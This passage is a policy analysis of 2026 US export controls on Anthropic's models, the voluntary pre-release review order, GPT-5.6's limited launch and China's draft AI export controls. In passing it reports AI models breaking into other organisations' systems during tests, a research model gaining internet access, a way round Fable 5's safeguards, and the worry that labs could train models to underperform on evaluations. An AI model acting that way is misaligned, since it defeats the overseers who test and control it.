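Lutnick relied on one regulation and one section of the 2018 act. The regulation, section 744.22, lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this might happen with Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report on the letter carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He didn't say what the users might do with the models or what evidence he had. Mayer Brown thinks the public reports about the models' hacking abilities gave the fear some basis.

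The licence requirement is poorly matched to the risk, because it covers all foreigners while the risk comes from a few countries. Spies using front companies and false names could easily evade a ban limited to Chinese and Russian customers, which Commerce could cite in defence of the broader rule. But they could also evade the broader rule by posing as Americans.

Brian Egan stresses this breadth in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Commerce has regularly sent private "is informed" letters to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules. But it had never used one to bar all foreigners from a product. Egan adds that private orders to single companies leave the public and the rest of the industry guessing what the threat is, though such orders may have been the only tool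 left to an administration that had rejected broader safety rules.

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of the act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the section before. Four House members, two from each party, asked about it in their 18 June letter to Lutnick. Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) lists twelve questions. The members asked whether Commerce had followed the act's process for identifying an emerging technology, which involves other agencies and public notice, and if not, why it thought it could skip it. They also asked whether the worrying ability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether Commerce had tested competitors' models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. They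 requested answers by 26 June.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export bureau, defended the order at a House hearing in July, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said no interagency review had taken place and none was necessary, because "is informed" letters don't need the formal approval from other departments that licence applications do. This explains Commerce's practice under the regulation but doesn't answer the question about the act's separate process for emerging technologies. Kessler also denied that a call from Amazon's chief executive had caused the order, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the dangers of the model spreading. He identified CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments.

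One congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the procedure in the June executive order. That procedure is voluntary, but a company that takes him seriously may submit a model for review to avoid another letter, even if it believes the letter would be unlawful. The legal theory can therefore influence companies without a court ever approving it. In August, senators were still asking the administration which legal authorities it meant to use to restrict AI models (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).

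Commerce might have acted more openly by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category on the control list, to describe the technical features of models that concern the department. Every developer could then check its own models against the description. But a listing would only make a model a controlled item, and would not make using that model an export.

Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute either. The president can use emergency economic powers to restrict services, and US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Berman Amendment prevents the president from using those powers to restrict "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers.

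### The Legion LegalTech suit

Anthropic chose to negotiate, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion makes litigation software. Press reports disagree about whether it is American or Canadian, but Mayer Brown says it has employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral" to building and running its product. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business.

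Legion asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the 2018 act. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. Its focus on Commerce's authority makes sense because the act exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary law under which companies challenge agencies. A plaintiff usually has to show that officials went beyond what Congress allowed or violated the Constitution, not just that they were unreasonable.

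The case was still pending on 30 June, when Commerce withdrew the controls, which gave Legion most of what it wanted. Judges normally dismiss a case once the challenged order is no longer in force. They can make an exception if the government withdrew the order voluntarily and could easily reimpose it, and Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the controls. As far as public reports show, the suit has not led to a ruling on whether hosted use is an export.

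That leaves other providers unsure whether they need licences. Mayer Brown warns that if Commerce can regulate remote use, its reasoning could apply to any company that offers AI products in the cloud, especially security tools that find software flaws. A start-up in Boston that sells such a tool to a hospital in Toronto would have to consider whether each scan needs a licence. Mayer Brown also offers a narrower reading of the order, that Commerce was worried about what these two models could do and wasn't claiming authority over AI models in general.

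### What export law can do about published weights

Export law is least effective once a developer has published a model's weights, because the regulations exempt published material and nobody can retrieve the copies. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, since foreign developers need them to train models and users need them to run large ones.

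Commerce could also try to control the publication of model weights, as it did with encryption source code in the late 1990s. It treated posting that code online as an export unless the programmer took steps to keep foreigners from downloading it. A similar rule for weights would require developers to check who was downloading them. A Just Security article on controls for open models argues that such checks would destroy the open access that makes these models useful, while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Foreign developers could also keep publishing their own models.

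The Biden administration exempted open weights from its 2025 rule, and the Trump administration has been even friendlier to them. In August 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, contrasted the administration's support for open models with an earlier debate in Washington about banning them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. The objection has some merit, but it doesn't show that a control on publication would keep a popular model from reaching foreign users for long.

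The exception for published material also complicates Commerce's position on hosted models. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exception because Fable 5 was widely available. This seems doubtful, since Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but kept the model itself secret. But if Commerce says that using a model releases its technology, then Anthropic had released that technology to anyone in the world who signed up, which begins to look like publication. Commerce could point to the restrictions in Anthropic's terms of service, but it would be arguing that the company had disclosed the technology to every user without making it public.

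### Whether licensing weights restricts speech

A rule that requires permission before publication is a prior restraint, the kind of restriction on speech that American courts distrust most. A licence requirement for weights would be a prior restraint only if weights are speech. In *Bernstein*, the judges protected source code because programmers read it and learn from it. People do not read weights to find out what their author thinks, and *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that weights differ from source code because they work mainly as instructions for machines.

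An essay in Lawfare sets out the opposing view that language models are models of expression, made from human writing, and so have a strong claim to count as "pure speech". But a file can be made out of speech without expressing anything to the people who receive it. *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, also in Lawfare, takes a position in between. It doubts that a chatbot's opinions are communications from any human being, but accepts that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

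Even if weights count as speech, the government could still regulate what they do. The court in *Junger* said that source code deserves protection, but that the government can regulate it more than a pamphlet because it has a practical function. Commerce would have to show that its rule served an important purpose other than suppressing ideas, and that the rule didn't restrict much more speech than necessary. Keeping a hostile army from getting a tool for attacking power stations would probably meet the first requirement, but a worldwide ban on a general-purpose model would have trouble meeting the second.

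Limits on hosted use may raise a stronger free-speech claim than limits on weights, because users receive readable text. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they would still treat limits on open release, or on access through a developer's servers, as prior restraints. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) bases its case partly on a right to information. The strength of a free-speech claim would depend on who made it. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a company in Paris would have little basis for a claim. The French engineer in California would have a stronger claim, because the Constitution protects the speech of foreigners who live in the United States.

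Because so much is unsettled, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system for weights include free-speech protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court described the standard protections in 1965, in a case about film censors. A censor must decide quickly and, to stop a film, must go to court and prove that the law permits the ban. Commerce did none of this in June 2026. Lutnick's order took effect immediately and "until further notice", and Anthropic had to persuade the department to lift it.

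## Government review before release, June to December 2026

President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary pre-release review of the most capable models ten days before Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order stated that it did not establish any licensing of AI models. But OpenAI said in July that the government had given its new model the go-ahead. The White House finished writing the review procedure in August and decided not to publish it.

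### What the order provides

The White House gave its reasons for the order in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It argued that increasingly capable models raise security problems that government and industry have to handle together. It promised to work "hand-in-hand" with companies and denied "picking winners and losers".

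In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark to test how well a model can hack. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies share the assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A company training a new coding model can therefore ask the government whether the model will be covered, but can't work this out itself.

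*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the benchmark lays the groundwork for a mandatory review, even though the order says it does not create one. Any such review would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous, and the centre thinks the benchmark is a stronger basis than President Biden's 2023 order.

The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before the public does, though press reports often describe the 30 days as the period before public release. If a developer gives the government a model on 1 September, its partners may have to wait until 1 October, and the public until later.

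A May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days for its review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives objected that the longer period would slow releases. A longer review would also have weakened the case for giving defenders a head start. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. A 90-day review would have used up between two-fifths and three-quarters of that lead before any bank or power company could start looking for flaws, compared with at most a quarter for a 30-day review.

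The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, to protect critical infrastructure and promote "secure innovation". Because only selected organisations get early use of a model, the procedure is a strategic control as well as a safety review. The agencies doing the review may also benefit from early access. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Whether an agency may use a model for its own operations during the 30 days depends on the usage limits that the order directed officials to write into the framework.

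Trump also ordered a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws. It is meant to prevent duplicate scanning of software, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches are most urgent. That could ease the backlog Anthropic had described in Project Glasswing, where partners found flaws faster than anyone could fix them. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reports that the White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear how the government would fund it, since the Treasury's request for the 2027 fiscal year did not specifically include money for it.

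A separate provision directs officials to help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". These defenders are the most likely to miss out when places are scarce, but the order does not guarantee them a place.

The order's licensing clause is narrower than officials have sometimes suggested. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. It does not stop officials from restricting a model under another law, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied on export law, so it did not breach the order's wording, though it fitted the spirit badly. A company could not have used the clause against him in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

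The administration also had little choice but to use the word "voluntary". The order cites no statute, and Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without citing one or getting Congress to pass a new one.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The new policy first affected a launch in late June, when two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a few partners that the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed it with Lutnick on 24 June.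 The source said Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

OpenAI agreed, and the preview began on 26 June. Altman wrote publicly that this was "bad news" and that the company had been planning an open launch. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company had accepted the limit as the quickest route to a general release.

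Accounts differ on how customers were chosen. OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, and by its account the company gave names and officials gave feedback. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, wrote that the government had to clear each customer first, and Gao (2026, in Chinese) also reported that officials approved customers one by one. Feedback amounts to approval if the company drops a customer whenever officials object. The public accounts don't show whether officials objected to anyone.

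The preview covered three models. Sol was the most powerful, Terra was cheaper, and Luna was the cheapest. OpenAI said Terra performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already available to everyone, at half the price. A small company that wanted to cut its costs by using Terra had to wait because of concerns about Sol's capabilities. Officials had some reason to hold back all three, since OpenAI reported that each model did much better on hacking tests when it had more time to reason. But even Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level on OpenAI's risk scale.

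CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI announced that night that it would release the models two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a denial from a White House official, who said that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

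OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). By then the company was saying it had received a green light, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026). Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. If the changes OpenAI made in these talks improved the safeguards, users gained something from the delay.

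The table compares the order's procedure with what happened to GPT-5.6, whose preview took place before officials had finished the framework.

| Stage | Under the order | With GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether the model is covered | The NSA's director determines a classified threshold | Officials considered it "Mythos-like"; the benchmark was not due until 1 August |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before other partners | Some time before 26 June |
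| Choosing partners | Developer and government together | OpenAI gave names, officials gave feedback |
| Use by partners only | No limit stated | 13 days |
| General release | No government permission required | 9 July, after what OpenAI called a green light |

The release decision does not seem to have rested "entirely" with OpenAI. The White House official was right about the law, since nothing in the order would have stopped the company from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed its plan because the government asked. At the time, Fable 5 was still offline because of Lutnick's letter, and Lutnick was one of the people asking questions about GPT-5.6.

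### Who chooses the trusted partners

Eight days after the launch, CNBC reported that the administration was taking over decisions about who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Quartz's summary of the report (2026), Gold Eagle would decide which partners got access, and companies would need the government's approval before adding any to a launch. This would apply to partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar group for its cybersecurity model. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the claim, but it relies on the same anonymous CNBC sources as the Quartz article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

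A White House official again replied that the administration does not approve releases and that companies decide their scope. The order doesn't fully support either account. It assigns the clearinghouse to work on software flaws and gives it no power over access to models. But the separate section on frontier models gives officials a part in choosing early partners. Perhaps officials consider their views on a partner advice, while the companies feel unable to ignore them.

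The uncertainty is a problem for customers too. Before July, a bank that wanted early access to a hacking model knew it had to persuade Anthropic or OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports confusion about how the "trusted partner" programme works, and describes membership as perhaps among the most sought-after in corporate America. A large bank can ask its lobbyists in Washington to find out how it works, but a regional water company probably has none and may not know whether to approach the developer, the Treasury or the White House.

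### The unpublished framework of August

On 3 August a White House official said the government had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies. The official would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

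The next day, White House staff went through the framework with industry. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. Gao adds Google and puts the total at more than ten. It was still unclear whether the text was final, and people at the meeting discussed holding another meeting. Uninvited companies did not learn what was in the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

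Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from the order, which listed what officials had to cover. The framework should explain how a developer finds out whether its model is covered, how partners are chosen, and how the government will keep a model secure and confidential while it has access. Gao reports, citing two people at the meeting, that Trump's advisers told companies the government would not start voluntary testing of open-weight models for now. The framework therefore applies only to closed models.

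This exemption spares developers of open models a delay, but review before release is most useful for these models because nobody can recall them afterwards. Still, the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, which are unlikely to send them to the NSA, and reviewing only American open models might push users towards Chinese ones. If AISI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models is right, current open models should also be weaker at hacking than the closed models under review. This last argument for the exemption becomes less convincing each time an open model matches an older closed one that officials had wanted to examine.

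Gao reports that the White House had not put a single department or official in charge of the review, and that Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross led it together. A company that disagreed with one of them might not know who would make the final decision.

Pressure to publish the framework grew over the following weeks. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported on 9 September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the text released, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A day later, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not released the text, even as worries about AI threats increased. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which gave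 the public more reason to ask how the government was checking new models.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked which models it covered, who could read it and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. There is no public sign that the White House has released it since. AISI's test results of 1 December partly answer the last question. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off, so the framework did not keep those models from the British government altogether. The results don't show whether AISI had the models before the public did.

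The government has also told the public less about its own tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order. CAISI had been the most likely source of independent American assessments of what new models can do.

### GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2

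No public account explains how the framework applied to the major models of autumn 2026, and outsiders cannot be sure which of them it covered. It almost certainly covered GPT-6 Astra if officials set the threshold near the level that worried them in June, when they asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. That model fell short of "Critical" on OpenAI's scale, and OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as having reached that level.

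The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Google could not have put all four through consecutive 30-day reviews in that time, so either the reviews overlapped or were shorter, or some of the models were not covered. This is slight, indirect evidence that the framework had not created a long queue for review, at least for Google.

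Outsiders cannot easily tell why a company has limited a model to some customers. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking on 28 October, Google had opened it only to selected users. Companies often do this to test a product or because they are short of computing power. But after GPT-5.6, excluded customers might reasonably wonder whether officials had asked for the limit, and they have no published rule to check. The same is true of Anthropic's decision in November to offer Claude Fable 5.2 generally and keep Mythos 5.2, the same model with weaker safeguards, for approved organisations. Anthropic had divided its models this way before the government became involved, so the split alone is not evidence of official pressure.

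### Pauses the companies chose themselves

Companies also stopped or slowed work without any known government order or request. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes the company made, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training and a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

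On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

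A delay in training affects customers only later, when the model arrives behind schedule. Anthropic's pause in general releases is closer to what happened with GPT-5.6, because people may have to wait for a model that already exists, and the wait is the same for them whatever the reason. But Anthropic can end its pause when it is satisfied with its filters, and a competitor is free to release a similar model in the meantime. When officials ask for a delay, the developer must persuade them before it can safely go ahead, and they can ask its competitors to delay too.

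A company may also hold a model back partly because it expects officials to object. There is no public evidence that this was the reason for any of the autumn pauses, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the review procedure is unpublished.

### What a company risks by refusing

A developer can legally decline the review. It would be taking several risks.

- Commerce might send it an export-control letter, as the department's export chief, Jeffrey Kessler, hinted to Congress in July. Such a letter takes effect at once, even if a court might later find it unlawful.
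- It might launch a model without knowing that the NSA considers it covered. Withdrawing a model that customers already rely on usually does more damage than delaying one they have never used.
- Agencies might stop buying from it. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over contract terms, not over model review, but any developer with government customers will remember the case.
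- Its investors might lose confidence. Insurance Journal (2026) observed that the June controls came as Anthropic, valued at more than $900 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position can't easily afford an unexplained shutdown.

Anthropic has less freedom than the other companies because it promised early access to future models when it was trying to get Fable 5 back, and Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments.

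Taking part also has drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service warns that companies may face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of attempts to break its safeguards. Federal systems holding these details would also be an attractive target for hackers. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for a 30-day access period in their release plans. Those 30 days are valuable to a developer racing a rival.

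Still, most commentators think a leading company has no real choice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form". Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary" system of licensing and preapproval, and cites the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as proof. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Gao that companies have no room to refuse once the White House decides a model is a security risk. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by Center for American Progress, describes the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every future frontier model.

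The critics are mostly right, but the Anthropic case is weaker evidence than they suggest. Anthropic had not refused a review, since officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards, and Lutnick acted only after Amodei declined to take the model offline. The case shows what may happen to a company that turns down an urgent request, but no company has publicly tested what happens if it skips the review. Kessler's remark suggests that officials would like companies to expect the same treatment for skipping it.

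Review is therefore voluntary under the law, but the word "voluntary" is misleading about the choice facing OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It is more accurate for a company whose best model is well below the frontier, which has little reason to fear a letter, though it can't be certain that it is below a threshold it has never seen.

### Whether the review needs to be secret

The best argument for a classified benchmark is that a published one would be less useful. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that laboratories could try to "game" benchmarks to get around regulation. A developer that knew the tests might train its model to underperform on them and stay just under the threshold. Published tests might also reveal what the NSA knows about attacking and defending particular systems. And if models' hacking ability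 keeps improving as fast as AISI has measured, officials will need to revise the threshold often, which is easier without a public rule-making each time.

Flexibility can also help companies. Officials and OpenAI settled the release of GPT-5.6 in about two weeks, while firms applying for ordinary export licences often wait months. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription service Every, told Axios that government involvement was "actually super important" if officials could find the right balance between safety and broad access.

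These arguments support secrecy about the tests much more strongly than secrecy about the procedure. Trump's order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The White House official who spoke to Axios in August did not claim that the framework was classified, only that the administration would not "broadcast" everything that was unclassified. Officials could publish the deadlines, the criteria for choosing partners, the limits on how agencies may use a model and the name of the person who settles disputes without helping anyone cheat on a hacking test. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

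Without published criteria, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat companies equally. Officials thought Anthropic and OpenAI had models of about the same hacking ability, but Anthropic got an order that led to a worldwide shutdown, while OpenAI got a request and a 13-day preview. This may have been fair, because Anthropic's Fable 5 was already public and researchers had reported a way round its safeguards, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched its model. Or officials may have been harsher on a company they disliked.

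Conner describes two more alarming hypothetical cases. The administration could secretly give the Republican Party early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats, or it could hold up one company's model while approving a rival's in which the president's family had invested. He has no evidence that either has happened. He also accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But he argues that the current arrangement would hide any abuse. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, made the same complaint to a broader audience, describing an informal licensing regime with "no consistent rules".

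The charge that secrecy favours large companies is partly right. Three of the largest developers commented on the draft, and a select group saw the result, so they can plan their launches around it. A newer developer whose model is approaching the frontier may not learn the rules until it has announced a release date, and investors have to allow for that when deciding whether to fund it. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". However, few start-ups can afford to train a model that would concern the NSA, and those that publish their weights are exempt for now. The large developers also face the delays.

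Secrecy probably does more to favour large customers. Many more organisations want early access than will ever train a frontier model, and they compete for a limited number of places under criteria they can't read. A multinational bank that already works with the Treasury can find out what officials want, but a rural hospital has no comparable way to do so, even though the order names rural hospitals among those it is meant to help.

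## China's limits on foreign access to its models

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies online and invited public comment, whereas the White House kept its review framework unpublished. Developers abroad had reason to worry, because many relied on cheap Chinese models that they could download and adapt. But the draft mainly covers moving technology out of China, and it leaves foreigners free to use a Chinese model through a website or an app.

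### Controls that China already had

China has regulated chatbots since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. A company that offers the mainland public a service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* explains that generative AI poses political and security problems for the Chinese government. The rules give officials some influence over what people in China can read. They don't apply to companies that serve only foreigners, so they do little to limit foreign access to Chinese models.

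China's rules do limit Chinese access to foreign models. A foreign provider has to meet the same requirements as a Chinese one, and the regulator can have its service blocked if it doesn't. OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve China anyway, so an engineer in Shanghai who wants to use Claude faces restrictions from both China and Anthropic. Her employer may add its own. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10 July 2026, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). Anthropic had refused to serve Chinese-owned companies since September 2025, so the ban suggests that some Alibaba staff still had access.

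China controls what leaves the country mainly through a catalogue of technologies that applies to all exporters. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre, exporters may not send prohibited technologies abroad and need permission to export those on a much longer restricted list.

China added AI to its restricted list in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, one of the new entries was technology for sending people personalised information based on data analysis. That describes the kind of software that picks a TikTok user's next video, so ByteDance would have needed Beijing's permission to sell it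 to an American buyer. The timing suggests officials wanted a say in the sale. No AI technology was on the prohibited list when Clifford Chance wrote in 2023.

Beijing also controls the sale of companies and the movement of people, because a buyer or a new employer can acquire technology even if no one sends a file abroad. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In early June the government tightened control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters article in *The Straits Times*, reports that officials were investigating whether Manus and other start-ups had broken export law by moving abroad. *The Straits Times* also reported that China had extended travel curbs to top AI staff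 at private firms. A founder who hopes to sell to an American company therefore has to consider Chinese export law even after moving her headquarters abroad.

### The July 2026 talks

On 8 July Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and attendees included the state planning agency, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models. Reuters relied on three anonymous sources, and neither the agencies nor the companies responded to its questions.

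Two of the sources said the limits might cover both closed and more open models, including unreleased ones. One said officials had also discussed restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups and making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law. Officials had not settled the scope, and the limits might apply only to future models.

At a roundtable in May, legal experts proposed three tiers of control for open-source AI, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers of basic tools would only file a form, and developers of more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers of the most sensitive frontier models could not publish them at all, or could release them only inside China. The proposal was not government policy, but it would have ended the open release of China's strongest models.

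Later in July the *Financial Times* reported that the discussions also covered training data and chips. Officials had asked companies whether foreign firms such as Qualcomm and TSMC should be barred from making advanced chips to Chinese designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs* notes that Reuters could not verify the report. The plans were in some tension with President Xi Jinping's remarks a week earlier, when he presented wider access to Chinese AI as part of China's offer to developing countries.

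Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security firm 360, had publicly called for a Chinese equivalent, though his company sells security products to the government and would benefit from the alarm.

Concern about Mythos makes more sense as a reason to limit exports if officials expected Chinese companies to build a similar model, since keeping Chinese models at home would not protect a Chinese power station from Mythos itself. If a Chinese equivalent were published, criminals and foreign intelligence services could use it against China. Officials may also have concluded from the US suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June that the US government now considered such models too valuable to share, and that China should restrict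 its own. The public record doesn't show which reason mattered more.

### What the October draft covers

The proposals of 16 October were milder than the talks had suggested. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology want to add 40 technologies to the export catalogue, including 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. They would ban the export of 14 and restrict the export of the other 26.

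The AI entries cover models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. One prohibited technology is software that uses AI to write malicious code and keep altering it. Wallstreetcn's summary of the draft (2026, in Chinese) lists two more: models trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under Chinese data law, and high-performance agents designed mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. Models trained on "important data", the next class down, would be restricted, as would AI tools that help find software flaws. The restricted list also includes some advanced AI chip designs, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times.

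The commerce ministry told reporters in published answers (2026, in Chinese) how the controls would apply to different ways of selling a model. The test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The table shows the result for each way of selling a model on the restricted list.

| How a foreigner gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a website, an app, an online software service or an API (a connection that lets other programs send requests) | Outside the controls |
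| As a light version that runs on a local device | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| By downloading weights that the developer wants to publish | Automatic licence |
| On a cloud that the Chinese company owns abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| On the foreign customer's own servers | Licence needed |

A German manufacturer might want to run a closed Chinese model on its own servers so that its designs never leave the building. If the model was on the restricted list, the developer would need a licence, and the manufacturer would have to wait for it. The manufacturer could use the model through an API without a licence, but its designs would pass through the developer's computers.

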